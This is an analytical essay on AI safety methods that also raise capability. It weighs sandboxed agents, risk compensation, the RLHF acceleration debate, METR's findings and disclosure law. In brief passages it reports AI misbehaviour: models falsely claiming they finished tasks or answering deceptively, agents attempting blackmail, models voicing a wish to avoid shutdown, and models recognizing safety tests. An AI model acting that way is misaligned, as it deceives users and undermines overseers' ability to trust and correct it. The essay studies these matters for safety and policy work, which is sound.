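In this example, the product is 1/4 × 6 = 1.5. The company could have let the agent do up to four times as much before losing all of the safety gain.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode allow a very rough version of this calculation. Serious unintended harm was about 0.38 times (2.4/6.3) as common in flagged auto-mode sessions as in manually approved ones. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (finished pieces of code submitted for review). If both ratios held for use in general, total harm would be about 0.48 times (0.38 × 1.25) its former level, and exposure could grow about 2.6-fold before total harm returned to that level. But an agent that runs unattended for hours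 may take many more actions for each pull request. The harm ratio also has the problems with flagged sessions described above, so this calculation only illustrates the figures a developer would need.

The product also needs a third ratio, for the change in how severe the average harmful action is. If the sandbox also keeps the agent away from anything irreplaceable, so that the average harmful action does half as much damage, the company's total becomes 1/4 × 6 × 1/2 = 0.75, and expected damage falls. If the company responds to the sandbox by giving the agent access to more important systems, the average harmful action does more damage, which raises the total. An average also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare disaster. A hundred lost drafts and one deleted customer database may come to the same total but call for very different precautions.

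The best reply to this calculation is that the company's 100,000 additional actions a month may replace riskier work. Perhaps its engineers had been running another agent with every check switched off, taking 30,000 actions a month with one in 5,000 causing harm. That agent would have added six harmful actions a month, so the company's starting point would have been eight, and moving all the work into the sandbox would reduce the total to three. Replacing just 5,000 of the unchecked actions would be enough to keep the total from rising.

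A restriction that people tolerate can prevent more harm than a stricter one they switch off. This could realistically happen with Claude Code. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

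However, auto mode automatically becomes the default only for users who haven't chosen their own default. Those who set Claude Code to bypass checks may at most get a prompt asking whether they want to change. So many of the users who were switched automatically were probably approving actions by hand, and the testers' 13.6% is the relevant comparison for them. To settle this, Anthropic would have to report what auto-mode users were doing before.

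### Whether people use up the safety

The company in the example ran its agent for longer because the agent had become safer. Economists call this risk compensation. People who feel better protected take more risks, which offsets some or all of the protection.

The classic study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the mid-1960s, American rules required seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars. Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict what the death rate would have been without them, and found that the actual rate was no lower. Fewer occupants died than predicted, but more pedestrians did, and there were more accidents. He argued that drivers were less careful because they were less likely to be hurt in a crash.

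Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that Peltzman's totals mixed cars that had to meet the standards with vehicles that didn't. In a later study of seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that wearing belts reduced deaths among occupants, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers put other people at greater risk. Peltzman's full offset is therefore a poor default assumption, although partial compensation may well occur in some settings.

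Risk compensation is more likely with agents than with cars, because companies often adopt a sandbox so that the agent can do more, whereas drivers seldom choose a seat belt in order to drive faster. Anthropic writes in its account of containment that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It says that failures are becoming less likely but that the damage one could do keeps growing. Better safeguards probably explain some of the wider access, but the models also became much more useful over that year, which would have tempted companies to widen access anyway.

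Supervision may also change form rather than just decline. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Counting only approvals would miss this supervision. To learn whether it is using up the safety gain from a restriction, a company should record what its agents can reach, how long they run unattended and how often someone steps in, starting before it introduces the restriction.

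## Whether a method that also advances capability lowers risk overall

A company that adds up the harm from its own agents leaves out what competitors will do with the same method and what everyone will build next. Some people in AI safety therefore worry that a method can work exactly as claimed and still raise the total risk from AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. The method makes AI systems more useful.
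2. More useful systems attract money and users, which speeds up development or deployment.
3. Faster development leaves less time to solve the safety problems that the method doesn't address.
4. The lost time does more harm than the method prevents.

An invented example shows how much depends on the last premise. Suppose the next generation of AI systems has a 4% chance of causing a disaster through a fault the method addresses, and a 10% chance of causing one through faults nobody can fix yet. The method halves the first risk but brings the new systems forward by three months. The table gives the sum of the two risks, which is close to the combined risk when both are small.

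| | Fault the method addresses | Unsolved faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Method, if each lost month adds half a point | 2% | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| Method, if each lost month adds one point | 2% | 13% | 15% |
| Equal speed-up with no safety benefit, half a point a month | 4% | 11.5% | 15.5% |

The second and third rows have the same safety improvement and the same capability improvement, but total risk falls in one and rises in the other. Showing that the method also improves capability doesn't refute the safety claim, because the method still halves the fault it addresses. The capability gain doesn't support the claim either, since the last row has the same gain and no safety benefit.

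Nobody has measured how much losing a month increases risk. People in this debate mostly argue about the other quantities, some of which are easier to estimate.

### The order in which technologies arrive

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, for example by developing vaccines and sensors before biological weapons spread. He called this differential technological development. He doubted that people could permanently prevent a dangerous technology from being invented, but thought they could influence which technologies came first.

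This advice is easy to apply when the protective technology and the dangerous one are separate projects, such as a vaccine and a weapon. A dual-benefit method is partly protective and partly dangerous, so someone has to estimate whether it lowers risk overall.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest how to do that for AI. They imagine a researcher who improves a model's score on a safety test. The new model might be safer but no more capable, or both safer and more capable. They call the added capability in the second case a capabilities externality, because it is a side effect that the safety score doesn't measure. Since greater capability can prevent some harms and enable others, the second model's effect on overall safety is less clear.

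"Less clear" doesn't mean harmful. Their basic advice is to improve the balance between safety and capability, which amounts to differential safety progress. A more cautious version is to avoid capability gains altogether. The mask that stops the warehouse robot from moving into people satisfies the basic version but not the cautious one, because it also makes the robot learn faster. Few people would remove the mask for that reason, so the cautious version makes more sense as advice on which research to fund than as a test of whether a finished method is safe.

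It also makes more sense for general methods, because the first two premises are much more plausible for them. A better way of training language models may be useful to every developer, whereas a mask for one warehouse is of little use to anyone building a more powerful language model.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post that drew detailed criticism. He argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious safety proposals use the same components. He guessed that his work on RLHF and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

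Oliver Habryka, a critic who replied, thought the effect was far larger. In his view, human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion.

Christiano called this "totally unreasonable" at first, but part of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that.

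They still disagreed about time. Christiano estimated that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building very general systems. He credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes its share at least four to eight weeks. Even people who agree on the length of the delay could disagree about whether the research was worthwhile, because they may differ on how much risk each lost month adds. In the invented example, an eight-week delay would cancel nearly all of the safety gain if each lost month added one point of risk, but less than half of it at half a point per month.

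Both sets of numbers are guesses, but they depend on how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success, which experiments could measure. Christiano compared two of OpenAI's earlier models, one trained on good examples and one trained with reinforcement learning, and saw only a modest difference. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

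Habryka replied that human feedback made it much easier to stop a model from saying things that would embarrass its owner. He pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. An outside commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. But another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that even older models without such training did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. A fair test would train the same base model with and without human feedback, with equal effort, and then let determined users try to provoke both versions, because average benchmark scores would not measure the difference Habryka had in mind.

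If Habryka is right, the safety benefit itself made the product sell. Companies could release the model because it misbehaved less, and nobody could have had that benefit without faster deployment. This is a problem for the advice to choose methods that don't advance capability, because any method that makes a model fit for release will tend to speed up its release.

### Whether someone else would have done it

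Christiano said developers would certainly adopt human feedback sooner or later. Habryka was less sure, because the only capabilities-focused company he saw with its own version was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. He also objected that people had defended the research as work that might not otherwise happen, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it barely sped anything up.

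The objection that someone else would have introduced the method anyway is partly right. If another team would have done so a year later, the inventors are responsible for only one year of the extra capability, but they can also take credit for only one year of the extra safety.

The reduction doesn't have to be equal, though. Christiano's best answer is that doing the work early let safety researchers move on sooner to harder problems, such as how people can supervise a model when they can't easily judge its answers. A company that wanted a better chatbot would have had no reason to use the extra time on those problems.

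But he also conceded that much of the follow-up work didn't succeed with models the size of GPT-3. He had expected some of it to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed, so the head start, though real, seems to have been less useful than he had hoped. Researchers could have worked on something else while others developed human feedback. He found this the most convincing argument that the early work had little impact.

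A reader can estimate a newer method's head start by looking for independent teams working on the same idea. If three companies publish similar methods within six months, the first probably brought the capability forward by a few months at most. If competitors copied the method only after its inventors showed that it worked, the acceleration may have been much larger. Christiano's own history offers some evidence of this kind. He recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

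### The pace in 2026

In 2023, the participants mainly discussed how a useful product attracts investment. A useful model can now also speed up development directly by helping its developer do research.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

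METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, a combined benchmark score, had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

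METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. This estimate matters for the third premise because it suggests how much research on unsolved problems can be done before the next big advance. It does not measure how much safety methods contributed.

If capabilities research runs twice as fast and safety research doesn't speed up, researchers will finish half as much safety work before models reach a given level of capability. If AI also makes safety research 1.5 times as fast, they will finish three quarters as much. They will finish the same amount only if both speed up equally. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and many open safety problems have none. Safety research may therefore benefit less, though we can't tell from METR's figures.

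Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that can help estimate what one method could add. She assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments are roughly equally important in producing better algorithms. In such a model, if computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. She concludes that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, which is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that staff informally report.

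Suppose a sandbox lets a company's research agents work unattended, raising its total research labour by 10%. If the speed of discovering better algorithms scales with the square root of research labour, it would rise by about 5%. Overall progress would speed up by less, because it also depends on how much computing power goes into training. A year's progress would arrive at most about two and a half weeks early. That is a small drawback if the sandbox prevents serious harm, but ten such methods together would bring progress forward by several months.

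### Whether lost time matters equally

The third premise is that every month of safety research is equally valuable. Christiano disagrees because he thinks most effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to posing a real danger, so losing a month years before then matters little. He also argues that holding back useful methods creates an overhang, a gap between what AI could do and what people have noticed it doing. When the gap closes, he says, spending rises suddenly and progress speeds up, which cancels most of the time gained by the delay.

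ChatGPT's reception is some evidence of such a gap. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users within two months, even though much of the underlying ability was not new. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half because of the same figure. The figure is consistent with both views, because a gap that was bound to close can still close earlier than it otherwise would have.

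Christiano's reasoning also implies that a speed-up does more harm when dangerous systems are near. A week lost in 2018 came long before researchers could study capable agents, but if METR is roughly right about the present pace, a week lost in 2026 may fall in the period he considers most valuable. His defence of early human-feedback research therefore doesn't automatically apply to a method introduced today.

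In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic made a related argument for working with the most advanced models. It said that some serious problems may appear only in models approaching human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. It acknowledged that such research could speed up the development of dangerous technology, and said it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 partly for that reason.

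Hendrycks and Mazeika had already answered two versions of this argument. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study future safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important problems can already be studied, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger models. Other researchers say that a well-intentioned company should stay ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and think the money might do more good if spent on safety research.

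Anthropic's own work supports both sides. Its researchers could study blackmail by agents only because models had become capable enough to attempt it. But an older model was good enough for much of the work on fixing that behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested remedies using Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer among the company's best models.

The company has since become more worried about speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. This is compatible with the 2023 argument, because a company can believe both that safety research needs advanced models and that everyone is building them too quickly. But it then has to show that its own safety work justifies the speed it adds to AI development.

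### Methods that developers adopt unprompted

The main argument for welcoming a negative alignment tax is that developers will use a safety method that improves their product without being told to. A safety measure that slows a product down needs a law, a worried customer or a conscientious manager to push for it, and a competitor can gain an advantage by leaving it out. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn about advancing capability, but they also make the point underlying this argument, that designers include more safety features when those features cost less.

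The argument is stronger because a safety feature that speeds up training gives engineers a reason to include it from the start. A report for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding protection later costs more and is sometimes impossible.

However, competitors may copy only the part that speeds up learning. A company training warehouse robots can copy the mask over walls and leave out the mask over people, especially if the second one needs expensive sensors. A company training drones could copy the safe starting positions from Pizarro Bejarano's experiments, which sped up learning, and leave out the filter.

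The adoption argument is strongest when nobody can separate the safety benefit from the performance benefit. If a single change to the training data makes a model both more useful and less likely to deceive, a competitor that copies it for profit will get the honesty too. Even then, the competitor may tune the method for performance. For example, a shield has an adjustable level of acceptable risk, and the competitor may choose the level at which a robot learns fastest, even if the robot would injure fewer people at another level.

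Companies are more likely to adopt a method the more profitable it is, but they are also more likely to invent it without safety researchers' help. Safety researchers therefore add most when a method would be profitable but companies haven't realized this yet. Human feedback may have been such a case, if Christiano's memory of the early scepticism is representative.

Competitors who keep a method's safety component even where it slows them down probably value the safety. If they remove it as soon as they find another way to get the speed, they adopted it for the speed, and the original developer shouldn't count their systems as safer. Their announcements are weaker evidence of their motives, since a company has reason to mention safety in either case.

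### Whether the benefit lasts as models improve

The calculation also changes if the safety benefit fades while the capability gain remains. Suppose a training method prevents 80% of harmful actions in today's models, 50% in the next generation and 20% in the one after that, but speeds up the development of each generation by the same amount. The method may lower risk now but raise it two generations later.

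Training on human feedback could plausibly follow this pattern, because it rewards answers that people rate highly. People can judge a recipe or a short program fairly well, but they are much worse at judging a long piece of research. As the work gets harder to check, a model may earn more reward for answers that only look good. Christiano accepts that such training can hide problems this way, but replies that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes.

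One critic in the discussion thought human feedback was worse than this because it might make models act more like agents with goals of their own, including a wish to avoid being shut down. The critic cited an Anthropic study in which models trained with human feedback expressed such a wish. But another participant pointed out that the study found much the same behaviour in large models that had only been pretrained, so scale rather than feedback may explain much of it. Separating the two effects requires comparing models with and without human feedback training at several sizes.

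A developer can run that comparison on its existing models before applying a method to a stronger one. It should measure the harm prevented and the capability gained at each model size, because an average over all sizes would hide a benefit that shrinks as models grow. Results from three or four sizes won't reliably predict the next generation, particularly if larger models are better at recognizing safety tests. But if the safety benefit fell by half between a small model and a large one, the developer has little reason to assume it will hold in the next generation.

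## What a safety report on such a method should state

When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind releases a major model, it publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card), which describes what the model can do and how it did in safety tests. Each company also has a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities to look for and what protection to have ready before release. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Most of the safety comparisons in these documents compare a new model with its predecessors. Such comparisons help a customer choose a model, but they can't show whether a particular method made the new one safer.

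### What the companies compare

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic openly calls the model "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with Opus 5, and an improvement over Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to falsely claim that it had finished a task. But the models differ in many ways, so a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 makes fewer of these false claims because it is more honest or because it finishes more tasks.

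OpenAI made the same kind of comparison when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In a sample of conversations typical of real ChatGPT traffic, deceptive answers fell from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5. Greater capability could explain some of the fall, because a model that gets stuck less often has fewer failures to cover up. Another OpenAI test mostly rules out that explanation. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Being better at reading images doesn't help when the image is missing, so this is good evidence that GPT-5 was more honest about what it couldn't do. The test doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

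Google published less in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gave the change from Gemini 2.0 Flash (4.1% worse on the safety of text answers, 9.6% worse on answers about images) but not how often either model broke the rules. Google attributed the decline partly to false alarms in the grading, and it described a tension between following instructions and following safety policy. If better instruction-following caused part of the decline, then a capability gain was measured as a safety loss, which is the reverse of safetywashing.

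Developers sometimes test a version of a model that lacks some of its safety training. Anthropic gave a manipulation test to a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1, which was trained to help without refusing. The variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and the people being manipulated were simulated. Companies use such variants to learn how dangerous a model would be if its refusals failed. If they gave both the variant and the released version the same tests of harm and general performance, they would also learn roughly what harm the refusal training prevents and how it affects general performance.

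Anthropic could run another comparison with little extra work, because its Fable and Mythos products share one underlying model and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8, and reasoned that Fable 5 would be similar. That is sensible for the model itself, but Anthropic would have to test both products against the same attempts at misuse to find out what the safeguards add.

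A safety report should state which part of the system provides the protection. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says it largely dealt with some issues, including child safety, by changing the system prompt (standing text that the model reads before the user's message) of claude.ai, its own chat service. Another company that builds an app on the same model writes its own prompt, so its users don't automatically get that protection.

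Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of a developer separating the rate of harm from the total harm. Anthropic introduced the model as its most capable, with far higher benchmark scores than Opus 4.6. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, Anthropic called it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Anthropic also wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rarer occasions when it misbehaves. The accompanying risk report judged overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Quoting only the "best-aligned" statement would be accurate but would mislead readers about the risk.

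Safety frameworks are mostly used to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has separate reports for a model's dangerous capabilities and for its safeguards. The company must judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, which it can do without knowing how much each one contributes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes further by arguing separately that its models are unlikely to be badly misaligned and that other protections would probably limit the harm if they were. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

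### An outside check

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and doubted that such a small survey could reveal much about overall risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

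The August dispute was over an arguably true sentence in Anthropic's public report, which said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

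The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

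Anthropic said it made redactions to avoid helping competitors go faster, but they limited this check too. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Other reviews involved much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and received benchmark scores and other information from Anthropic. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary. Any of these reviews could be described as "independent", so a reader should check what the reviewers saw and who controlled the text.

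One reason to be generous about the gaps is that a company punished for every disclosure may well disclose less. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

Confidentiality is a weaker reason for omitting an on-off result. If a developer publishes that its model deceived testers 12% of the time without a training method and 4% with it, competitors learn that the method reduces deception, but not how to build a stronger model. The size of the capability gain may be more sensitive, but the developer could give a range and let an outside reviewer confirm the exact number.

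### A short reporting form

A useful report on a dual-benefit method could fit on one page. The table shows what it should contain, using the strict shield from the Snake experiment as an example.

| What to state | The Snake shield |
|---|---|
| The harm | Collisions that lose the agent a game |
| The part of the system that prevents it | The shield, which blocks moves with more than a 1% risk of collision over the next 15 steps |
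| The phase covered | Use, while the shield is on |
| The baseline | An agent trained and used without a shield |
| Results with the constraint on and off | On: no games lost through collisions in 1,000, whether or not the agent trained with the shield. Off: 698 wins for the agent trained with the shield, 870 for the one trained without it. A count of collisions with the shield off should go here too |
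| The capability change | With the shield on in use, training with it made no clear difference (906 wins against 913) |
| The expected change in use | None that matters, because crashes in a video game hurt nobody |
| Assumptions that would void the claim | The shield stays on, its model covers how the opponent moves, and the agent has a low-risk move available |

The sentence "shielding makes the agent safer" doesn't survive this. "Shielding" could mean training with the shield or playing with it, "the agent" could mean the policy alone or the policy plus the shield, and "safer" needs a comparison. An accurate version would be:

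> No agent lost any of its 1,000 test games through a collision while the shield was on, whether or not it had trained with the shield. When the shield was off, the agent trained with it won 698 games, and an agent trained without one won 870.

A shorter headline such as "The shield prevents collisions while it is on" is fair if a warning against running the shield-trained policy without the shield appears nearby.

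Most of the entries are easy to provide. The exception is the result of training without the method, which requires a second model, and no developer will train a frontier model twice just for a safety report. A developer can instead copy the model just before the method is introduced and train one copy with it and one without it for a while, or run the comparison on a smaller model and say so. If it has done neither, the entry should read "not measured", and the report should not credit the method with the improvement. For example, it could still say that the new model deceives users less often than the old one, but not that honesty training reduced deception.

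Developers will probably be least willing to report the expected change in use, because it requires a forecast that may embarrass them. Even a rough estimate would help, for example that customers will probably let the agent run unattended for three times as long. Readers could then check whether the harm rate falls enough to offset the extra unattended time.

### When a safety statement misleads

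Suppose a company correctly advertises that warehouse robots with its new mask injure 40% fewer people per delivery, but the mask covers only walls and the improvement came from better brakes introduced at the same time. The claim is true, yet most buyers would conclude that the mask prevents injuries. A buyer who installs the mask on older robots with bad brakes could get someone hurt. The failure to mention the brakes matters much less for a buyer who uses the whole new robot unchanged.

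California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits frontier developers, meaning those whose models are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for those penalties. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

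Because SB 53 covers "misleading" statements, it can apply to some true statements that omit the cause of a gain. But it covers only statements about catastrophic risk, not exaggerated claims about ordinary wrong answers or warehouse collisions. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. SB 53 also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This probably protects a researcher who honestly mistakes a capability gain for a safety gain, though the mistake becomes harder to call reasonable as the evidence on capabilities correlations becomes better known. Developers may redact the documents they must publish under the law, for example to protect trade secrets, but they must describe what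 kind of material they removed and why.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For their most powerful models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks, evaluations and safety measures, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code doesn't require an on-off test of each method.

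The AI Act has the stronger rule. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of such models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information." An answer that leaves out what caused an improvement could well count as incomplete. This rule applies to what a company tells the regulator. A separate EU directive on unfair commercial practices applies to what it tells consumers, and also covers misleading omissions.

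The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices whether the harm is large or small. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that credits a method with an untested safety gain therefore takes a legal risk, even if the claim later turns out to be right.

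Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, claimed both safety and performance, saying its scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless objects. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of exaggerating how well they did this. According to the complaint, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school made the scanners more sensitive, and false alarms rose to about 50%. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

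Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on September 30 that the FTC was investigating the two companies amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) includes the agency's confirmation that it then subpoenaed both. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and that the FTC requested marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards. Investigators could use these to compare what a company advertised with what it knew. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.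 None of these actions is a finding that either company deceived anyone.

A company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic's securities filing indicates it plans to do, must also avoid misleading investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under one part of the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. The Court's example of a half-truth was a child who ate a whole cake and told his parents he had dessert. A developer that never mentions a safety gain is merely silent, but one that advertises the gain under a method's name, knowing that something else caused it, is much closer to telling a half-truth.
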